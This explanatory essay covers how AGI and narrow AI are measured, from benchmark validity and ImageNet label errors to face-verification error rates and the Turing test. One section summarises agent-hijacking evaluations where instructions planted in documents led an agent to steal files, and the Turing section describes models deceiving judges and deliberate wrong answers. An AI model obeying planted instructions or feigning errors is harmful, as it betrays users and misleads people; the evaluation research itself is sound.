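# Measuring artificial general intelligence: why it is harder than measuring narrow AI, and how the definition decides the test

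## What it takes to measure an ability in a machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the breadth of ability of a human being. The field as a whole has not accepted an exact definition, and each definition calls for its own test, its own group of people to compare the machine with and its own pass mark. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task, such as recognising images, verifying faces or playing chess. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, such systems show intelligence only within their own domains. Because a narrow system has a defined task, its makers can count its errors. A general system has no such task, so a tester has to decide what to test it on.

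The earliest known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 conference paper on future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM says he popularised the term in 2007.

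The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, says the revival was a reaction to the field's narrowing. The chess system Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, and some researchers felt that their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, objects that the term was "a pejorative" for everyone else's research, some of which later helped advance machine intelligence. Generality is also a matter of degree. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in machines or in people, because abilities such as fast learning and long-term planning can conflict. If either is right, someone has to decide how broad a machine's abilities must be to pass a test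 for AGI, because the test cannot simply check whether a property is present.

### From a word to a verdict

The British driving test illustrates the steps in measuring an ability. The construct, or the property to be measured, is the ability to drive safely. Operationalisation turns that construct into a procedure that yields a score, in this case a drive on public roads with an examiner in the car. The tasks are the junctions, manoeuvres and hazards along the way. A scoring rule sorts mistakes by severity. Aggregation is the rule that combines many results into one, and here a single serious or dangerous fault fails the candidate, however good the rest of the drive. The threshold, or the score needed to qualify, is therefore zero such faults. Tests of machines usually add a human baseline, which is the performance of people on the same tasks. It depends on which people took part and how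 the testers measured them.

AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) analyse GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, as an example. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks are questions with short answers, and its scoring rule accepts only an exact match with the stored answer. They judge it generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but are warier of treating the score as evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension. Models also do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Rising scores also lead to saturation, where the best systems all score so near the top that the benchmark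 no longer distinguishes between them.

The slide from "maths problems" to "reasoning" begins when a tester has to replace a loose everyday word with something exact. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this step explication. His example was "fish", an everyday word that once took in whales and seals until zoologists replaced it with a concept that leaves them out. Carnap thought we should ask whether such a replacement is close enough to the old usage, exact, simple, and useful for stating general laws. He thought it made no good sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies these criteria to six definitions of intelligence (IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction) and defends an extended version of the prediction definition. A tester who starts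 from learning efficiency and one who starts from IQ scores will build different tests, even though neither has misread the word "intelligence".

Carnap also concluded that people arguing over "probability" in his day were confusing two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "AGI" may well also refer to separate concepts that no broader concept covers.

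A framework from the social sciences helps to separate disputes about what an ability is from disputes about how to test it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish the many meanings a word can have, one explicit definition, the instruments (scoring rules, instructions for human annotators, aggregation procedures) and the resulting measurements. People who know nothing about software can then dispute the definition, and engineers can dispute the instruments without reopening it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often seem to go straight to the instruments without settling on a definition. In one of their examples, mathematical reasoning, the MATH benchmark is based on problem-solving ability and FrontierMath on AI's potential contributions to mathematical research, so a high score on one and a low score on the other need not conflict.

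### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. In *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*, Baughan and Simpson describe a study at 20 British driving test centres in November and December 1998. Candidates took the practical test twice within a few days and learned neither result until they had finished the second. Of 366 candidates, 64% got the same result both times, 20% failed and then passed, and 16% passed and then failed. Chance alone would have produced matching results in about 52% of cases, since 37% passed the first test and 42% the second. The inconsistency probably came mainly from differences in traffic and in the candidate's form on the day rather than from the examiners, since two examiners in the same car agree closely.

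Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property that people take it to measure. A reliable test can lack it entirely. In Chen's example, if somebody defined intelligence as speed over 100 metres, a stopwatch would measure it very consistently. The evidence for the driving test's validity is mixed. *Equality in the driving test* (Smith, Christmas and colleagues, 2025) reports that men in Great Britain pass the practical test more often than women but have a higher risk of an injury collision once they start driving. If the test measured only safe driving, one would expect the reverse. Collisions also depend on how far, when and where people drive, so the finding does not prove the test invalid, but it does mean that a pass is a poor forecast of safety until someone has checked it against what happens on the road.

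Makers of AI benchmarks often skip that kind of check. Bean and colleagues, with 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without an error estimate, a reader cannot tell whether one model scored higher than another because it is better or by chance. The review's own judgments are only moderately reliable. When a second person read 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that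 companies release without peer review.

The more abstract an ability is, the harder it is to check whether a test measures it. The maker of a face-verification system can look up whether two photographs show the same person. But reasoning, as Wallach and colleagues point out, has no directly observable and universally accepted label to check a score against. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the score correlates with scores on related tests, is independent of unrelated factors and predicts behaviour outside the test. Scores on some maths benchmarks, however, correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should be unrelated to reasoning.

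### Five choices in every definition of AGI

Every definition of AGI involves five choices, openly or not. Whatever the wording leaves open, the person who builds the test will settle.

1. What counts as an achievement. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI models, cites definitions that turn on cognitive ability, on economically valuable work, on $100 billion in profits and on 10% growth in world output. These can come apart, since profit depends on prices and competitors as well as on what a system can do.
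2. Which tasks. A test is a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 27.0% of benchmarks relied partly on whatever material was easy to get. Authors of a calculator-free exam, for instance, pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's results on it predict little about problems with awkward numbers.
3. Which people to compare with. An unskilled adult, a typical professional and a leading specialist set very different bars. Mitchell, in Scientific American, adds that a machine with a person's exam score may still be unable to do the things that the person could go out and do.
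4. How to combine the scores. A tester can average them, count how many clear a bar, demand a minimum on every task or refuse to give a total.
5. What surrounds the model during the test. The harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and instructions. GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator, and Bean and colleagues would rather have the benchmark itself do the arithmetic, so that scores do not differ merely because testers set things up differently.

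Gubrud's definition shows how much a definition can leave open. The machine must be able to replace a human mind in an operation, but he expressly does not require it to be conscious. The tasks are industrial and military, from running a mine to planning a battle. He compares the machine with "the human brain" but doesn't specify whose. "Essentially any" operation comes close to requiring success on every task, but it leaves unclear how many exceptions are allowed. He also pictures the machine with a generous harness, including direct access to fast processors, databases and even robotic workshops.

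More recent definitions are more careful but still have gaps. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a graded scale of AGI. Scientific American notes that their paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human level of skill. Filling such gaps takes both technical work and value judgements about which abilities matter.

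Researchers also disagree about what a general score stands for. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate three ideas that researchers often hold together: that a system should do well across a broad range of tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that success comes from a hidden trait called intelligence. They illustrate this with engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who fixes the task set at handball and badminton gets a robot that fails at polo, while one who looks for a single "athletic intelligence" finds that the three games make incompatible demands. They conclude that evaluation needs only breadth, which they define as expected performance over tasks drawn from some environment. But an expected value requires a probability for each task, so someone must still decide how much each task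 counts.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose that two systems take four tests, each with a maximum score of 100.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 95 | 95 | 15 | 75 |
| System B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

If AGI means scoring above 90 on most tasks, A qualifies and B fails because none of its scores is close to 90. If it means scoring above 70 on every task, B qualifies and A fails because of its score of 15. A pass mark on the average score cannot separate them, because both pass at 70 and both fail at 80.

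The average also depends on the task list. Splitting the fourth task into two, with A scoring 15 on each, lowers A's average to 63 and leaves B's at 75. Dropping the fourth task raises A's average to 95. More generally, if the fourth task has weight *w* and the others share the rest equally, A averages 95 − 80*w*, which beats B whenever *w* is below one quarter. People who seem to disagree about how to add up scores may in fact disagree about how much the fourth task matters.

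Which rule makes sense depends on the use. If the scores are percentage chances of success, and a job requires all four tasks, with success on each independent of the others, A completes the job about 13% of the time (0.95³ × 0.15) and B about 32% (0.75⁴). But an employer who can give the fourth task to a person would much prefer A, which completes the other three 86% of the time, compared with 42% for B. Real models look more like A than B, with jagged profiles that combine very high scores on some abilities and very low scores on others.

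Difficulty adds a complication that the four-task example leaves out. Two models can share a mean although one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones, and Dhar and colleagues point out that the mean then predicts nothing about how either will do when the mix of tasks changes. They would plot ψ(*h*), the expected success on tasks of difficulty *h*, and measure how widely the successes spread:

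*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty, weighted by success. Their index of generality is 1/*S*, which is high for a model that succeeds on easy tasks and fails on all harder ones. Taken alone, the index can rank a stronger model as less general. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has an *S* of about 3.2 and an index of 0.31. If the cutoff is difficulty 10 instead, *S* is about 9.1 and the index is 0.11. A tester who adopts the index therefore needs a second number for the highest difficulty a model can handle, and a rule for combining the two.

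## Narrow systems: accuracy in image recognition and security in face verification

Image recognition had a fixed task and, for years, a clear score. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowd workers labelled with nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. From 2010, its creators ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

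*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which each photograph had exactly one stored label. The organisers chose the classes so that none contained another. Entrants trained their programs on the public images, ran them on test images whose labels the organisers kept secret, and sent the answers to a server for scoring.

The main score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which none of a program's five labels matched the stored label. The organisers knew that having one stored label per photograph was a problem, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes. A photograph of a desk may show a computer mouse, a keyboard and a phone, and a program that names the keyboard first has made no real mistake even if the stored label is "computer mouse". Top-1 accuracy, the stricter measure, counts only the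 first label.

According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. The 2010 winner used older methods. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a deep neural network, a program whose visual features come from training on labelled examples. By 2017 the benchmark left little room for improvement, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

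### How good is a person at ImageNet?

The usual human baseline is a top-5 error of about 5%. Russakovsky and colleagues measured 5.1% for one annotator and 12.0% for another. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports that the better annotator trained on the validation images (a separate labelled set for checking models) to learn which classes existed, and worked with a screen that showed 13 example photographs beside each class name. The main human errors were confusing similar classes, such as some of the 120 breeds of dog, and not knowing that a class was on the list. The baseline therefore depends on memory for the list and knowledge of dogs as well as on eyesight.

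Machine error fell below the human figure of 5.1% in 2015, though accounts differ on which system got there first. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94% in February, which its team believed was the first published result to beat the human figure. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, which won that year's contest with an error of 3.57%. The February result beat the human figure by only 0.16 percentage points, while the two human annotators were 6.9 points apart. If the organisers had used the second annotator as their baseline, machines would have reached "human level" by 2014 at the latest. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* also cautioned that its result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

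### New photographs, old labels

A model that makes few errors on one set of test images may make more on other photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing models were significantly less accurate on the new sets.

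One possible cause of the drop in accuracy was overfitting to the test. Researchers had spent years keeping whatever changes improved the score on the same test images, and some of those changes might have helped only on those images. If so, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new photographs, but they lost the least. Each point of improvement on the old test went with more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. The contest had therefore shown which models were better, but its scores were a poor guide to how often a model would be right on new photographs, even ones gathered in the same way.

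*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reported a 6% error rate in the labels of ImageNet's validation set, which are used to score image recognition systems. Researchers used a program to flag suspicious labels and had crowd workers check those, so the figure leaves out any mistakes the program missed. To estimate how many it missed, experts reviewed 1,934 images, 1,000 of them unflagged, and judged about 16% of the unflagged ones mislabelled. Unflagged images made up 89% of the set, so this adds about 14 points (0.89 × 0.16) and brings the total to nearly 20%.

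More recent estimates fall between those. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel the validation set from scratch, and estimated that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder. Non-specialists would find the two snakes almost identical, and the team identified this one by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) summarises an earlier check with ecologists, which also found that 12% of labels were wrong, in a set of 13,450 images that mostly show wild animals. In some of those classes,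 more than 90% of the labels were wrong.

The estimates differ partly because "what is in the picture" needs a definition too. Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to label every visible object. The results depended on how hard each annotator looked, because some objects were a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context. The team then told annotators to label only objects that stand out on first viewing, and repeatedly revised the class names and guidelines as new cases came up.

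Wrong labels also change what a very low error means. If 6% of the stored labels are wrong, an observer who names only things that really are in the picture will have an error of about 6%. The 2017 winner had an error of 2.25%, so unless the test labels were much cleaner than the validation labels, part of its score must have come from listing false labels. A program with five guesses can do that by luck or by learning the labelling habits of the collection it trained on. Volkov and colleagues have some evidence that programs learn these habits. Their corrected labels raise top-1 accuracy by at most 1.2% for models trained in the conventional way on labelled images, and by 5–6% for multimodal language models (chatbot models that also accept images). Some of the increase comes from a more lenient rule that accepts any of several valid labels, but that rule applies to both groups.

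The corrections do not erase the progress of the 2010s. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which used an earlier set of reassessed labels, found that gains on the original labels still came with gains on the corrected ones, though the link had weakened over time. Harder benchmarks can make the labelling problem worse. One way to build them is to keep the images that good models get wrong, but this also selects mislabelled images, because a model that identifies one correctly is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the labels in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong, plus or minus four percentage points.

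### Face verification has two error rates

In ImageNet every mistake counts the same. A lock that opens to a face can fail in two ways, by letting in a stranger or by keeping out its owner, and the two have very different consequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs free, regular tests of face recognition programs from around the world. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk about this work, goes through the steps. The program turns each of two photographs into a template, which is a list of numbers, and compares the templates to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold *T*, the system declares that the photographs show the same person. The two error rates are:

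FMR(*T*) = share of comparisons between different people that score *T* or higher

FNMR(*T*) = share of comparisons of a person with himself or herself that score below *T*

FMR stands for false match rate and FNMR for false non-match rate. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. At the extreme, the FMR approaches 0 and the FNMR approaches 1, so the system rejects nearly everyone, including the people it should accept. Neither rate means much without the other, so testers fix the FMR and compare programs on the FNMR. In practice, the system's owner chooses the threshold, which Grother treats as a matter of security policy.

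Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarises NIST's results as of 19 October 2026. The vendor competes in these tests, but its page also gives the best rival result and the median. NIST's summary table lists 451 developers with one program each, though not all have a result in every row.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
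| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

At the strictest setting, the best program wrongly rejects 14 of every 10,000 genuine travellers when it compares a visa photograph with one from the border. Kiosk photographs, which are taken unsupervised and often show a cropped or downturned face, produce over twenty times as many rejections even at a looser setting. Error rates also differ widely between products. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that a newcomer with an error of 1.08% on border photographs ranked 112th.

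A false match rate is also an average over pairs of people, and some pairs look much more alike than others. Grother describes one program set to a single worldwide threshold, with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Vietnam about once in 1,600. Apple claims a rate of about one in a million for Face ID, its system for unlocking phones, but warns that the probability is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Misses also vary with age. When one program searched for people ten years after they were first photographed in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men.

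### From one comparison to ten million

Suppose that a system has a false match rate of one in a million. In a one-to-one check, such as a traveller against a passport, a random stranger has one chance in a million of getting through, and the table suggests that a good program will seldom turn away the passport's owner. Now suppose that the police use the same threshold to search a database of 10 million faces for someone who is not in it. The search makes 10 million comparisons, so it should produce about 10 false matches:

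*N* × FMR = 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

The chance of at least one false match follows from a formula that NIST gives for a database of *N* people, on the assumption that the search works as *N* separate comparisons:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match. Here it is about 99.995%. To lower it to one search in a thousand, the owner would need a threshold with a false match rate of about one in 10 billion.

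This is a reason not to reuse a threshold from one-to-one checks in a large search. Large searches can still work, because the best programs separate genuine pairs from strangers widely enough to use much higher thresholds. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of one search in a thousand.

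Investigators often set no threshold. The program instead returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight with the highest scores, for a person to review. If the right person is not in the database, all eight are wrong, so the program alone has a false alarm rate of 100%. The relevant error rate is then that of the program and the reviewer together, and people find it hard to compare photographs of strangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests following mistaken matches in the United States as of March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant.

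Grother says a face recognition search will succeed 100% of the time if the program is recent and one of the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, the image is of reasonable quality, and nobody has manipulated it.

### Accuracy under a stated attack

The false match rate covers strangers who happen to look alike, so deliberate deception needs a separate test. Some attackers want to pass as another person, and others want to avoid a match with their own earlier photograph. An attacker can also use a morph, a single image that blends two faces and resembles both. If a passport office accepts one, two people can travel on the same document. Grother reports that programs that look for morphs in a single image can do well on the output of a morphing tool they were trained on, but that this accuracy does not carry over to other tools. A border agency therefore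 learns little from a high detection score unless it knows which tools the tester used.

For image recognition, researchers have made the idea exact. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a program mislabels it. The tester first states which changes the attacker may make, for instance any change *δ* up to a size ε. Robust accuracy is then:

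*R*(ε) = share of test images *x* with correct label *y* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every *δ* of size ε or less

Here *f* is the program. When ε is zero, this is ordinary accuracy, and as ε grows it can only stay level or fall. A figure for robust accuracy can be interpreted only if the tester states ε and how the size of a change is measured. It does not measure robustness to attacks outside the definition, such as a sticker on the object in the photograph. The figure is also usually too high, because nobody can try every permitted change. Testers instead run the strongest attacks they know and count the images the program still classifies correctly. Without a mathematical proof covering all the permitted changes, the result is an upper limit, which a better attack may lower.

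Any security score also depends on a list of threats. A system can be secure only against certain attackers with certain means, and testers must specify these before a test can begin. The list for a face verification gate is long but has some structure, because every attack must reach the system as an image and the system can make only two errors, accepting the wrong person or rejecting the right one.

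### Why the list stays open for general-purpose agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, files and a web browser to carry out tasks for a user. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes tests on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model. The agent had ordinary office tasks to do, and an attack counted as a success if the agent completed the attacker's task.

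The strongest attack already in the test collection succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this particular model, using one random set of tasks to devise them and another to measure them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same, unchanged model. Someone who had seen only the first figure would have thought the agent fairly safe, which was true in the narrow sense that it resisted most of the old attacks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for, including travel booking and banking.

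CAISI also added harms to the list, such as the mass theft of a user's files, and often got the agent to carry them out. The mean success rate across five harmful tasks was 57%, but this average combined tasks of very different severity, including sending an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient and letting the attacker run a malicious program. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the mean rose to 80%. If each attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have made success almost certain, so the agent must have been much more resistant on some tasks than on others. A single-attempt score therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can easily retry.

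Newer models are still vulnerable to attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, so such tests are useful for choosing between products. But a low count shows only how well a model resisted these participants during the contest.

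A tester cannot complete the list of threats for a general agent, because anything the agent can read may carry an attack and anything it can do with its tools may cause harm. Each new tool or type of document that makes the agent more general also adds threats to the list.

### The price of an error

A border agency can go further than counting errors, because it knows what each kind costs. Let *p* be the share of travellers who are impostors, *a* the cost of admitting one and *b* the cost of turning away an honest traveller for a manual check. The expected cost per traveller is:

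*L*(*T*) = *p* · *a* · FMR(*T*) + (1 − *p*) · *b* · FNMR(*T*)

In an invented example, one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, admitting an impostor costs $100,000, and manually checking a traveller after a false non-match costs $5. A strict threshold, with a false match rate of one in a million and a false non-match rate of 0.5%, costs about 2.5 cents per traveller. A looser threshold, with a false match rate of one in 1,000 and a false non-match rate of 0.1%, costs about 1.5 cents, so it is the better choice. If admitting an impostor costs $1 million instead, the strict threshold still costs about 2.5 cents but the looser one costs about 10.5 cents, so the agency should choose the strict one.

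Narrow systems are easier to measure because their use determines the task, the possible errors and how serious each error is. A face verification gate, for example, has one task and can make two errors, accepting an impostor or rejecting the right person. A tester of a general agent would have to choose the tasks and also decide how to weigh harms that range from a stray email to a stolen archive.

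Even so, the gate's score can fail as a measure of security, because the formula assumes that impostors are random strangers. If they carry passports with morphed photos that pass half the time, the strict threshold costs about $5 per traveller at the original prices, about 200 times the estimate, even though the false match rate measured in the laboratory is still one in a million.

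## The Turing test: being mistaken for a person

A tester who cannot list every task a general machine should do can let a person pick the tasks during the test. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought the question was too meaningless to discuss and that settling it by the ordinary use of the words would turn it into an opinion poll.

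In the original game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In today's standard version, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person.

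Typing hides the players' looks and voices, which Turing wanted to separate from intellect, and the questions can cover almost any subject. His examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 + 70764. The imagined respondent waits about 30 seconds and gives an answer that is too low by 100. Turing did not comment on the slip, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine in the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose because perfect accuracy would give it away, which means the game can reward a wrong answer over a correct one.

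### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Turing did not specify who the interrogators should be or what they should ask, and he set no numerical pass mark, so anyone who runs the test has to make these choices. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen made them for the best-known test of modern chatbots. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported on five-minute games, and the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added 15-minute games.

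The participants in the five-minute games were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then judged which was human and gave a reason. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

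Three of the machines were language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s program that looks for keywords and returns stock replies. In an example from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a user types "My father is afraid of everybody" and gets back a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could spot a weak machine, because a pass by a stronger one would mean little if they couldn't.

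The basic prompt told a model it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. It also gave background such as recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to reply as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

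| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the real people significantly more than half the time in both groups. LLaMa did so only among the Prolific participants. With the basic prompt, neither GPT model did significantly better than ELIZA.

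Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts concerned the witness's language (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%), such as dodged questions. Some could say only that the answer felt right. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried this, however, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences helped least. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers about love or the wind on one's face because their training data contain many descriptions of them.

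### How the set-up changes the result

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes with 205 Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games on Prolific. The extra time may have helped the interrogators, but a drop of that size could also be chance. GPT-5's lower win rate compared with GPT-4.5's could come from the change of model as well as the longer games.

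In many other tests, the judge talks to only one witness and has to compare that witness with a remembered idea of how people talk. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted with a person or a machine for two minutes. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when it was a machine. A judge with one witness can also err by calling everybody human, which is impossible when there are two witnesses side by side and the judge knows that exactly one is a machine.

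The choice of interrogators matters too. The students were harder to fool than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life and current slang. But age, knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use did not consistently predict accuracy. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, pay for correct verdicts or let interrogators practise with feedback, and any of these might make the test harder to pass. Some forecasting questions about AGI specify a stricter, two-hour adversarial test. The evidence so far suggests that AI judges would be worse than people at detecting machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, people judged 73% of dialogues correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45% and the best reached 63%.

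Turing's paper predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Readers often mistake this figure for a pass mark, but *Who are you?* points out that it was a forecast. If 70% were the pass mark, GPT-4.5 would have passed even with the basic prompt, since interrogators were right in about 64% of those games. ELIZA would have narrowly failed among the Prolific participants, who were right about 73% of the time. With a pass mark of 50%, ELIZA falls far short and GPT-4.5 passes only with the persona.

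Researchers usually count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, so a machine can easily pass because the study was too small to detect a real difference. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish after 36 games, in which 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Excluding the undecided verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from roughly 34% to 69%, so judges who could spot the machine two times in three might well have produced the same result.

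GPT-4.5's 73% win rate avoids this problem because it is clearly above 50%, but it is an odd result for a test of indistinguishability, since an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one of two real people might regularly be chosen over the other. That is a fair answer to the objection that the model failed by being too convincing. It also means, as they accept, that the win rate measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person.

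### Could a giant table of answers pass?

People who agree that a machine has passed the Turing test can still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reports that some people think language models have passed and therefore show intelligence, some think they have passed but are not intelligent, and others think they have not passed.

In 1981 Block argued that even flawless conversation would not prove intelligence. He worried that judges might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style, or accept a mindless one because they were gullible. To set that problem aside, he supposed we could define a "sensible" reply without relying on judges. On the view he attacked, a system then has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

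Block's counterexample is a machine that stores every possible sensible conversation up to some length, say an hour. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Its replies would always be sensible, yet it would only match strings. Block said that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" (quoted in Drew McDermott, 2013, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*). He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers and not only on the answers.

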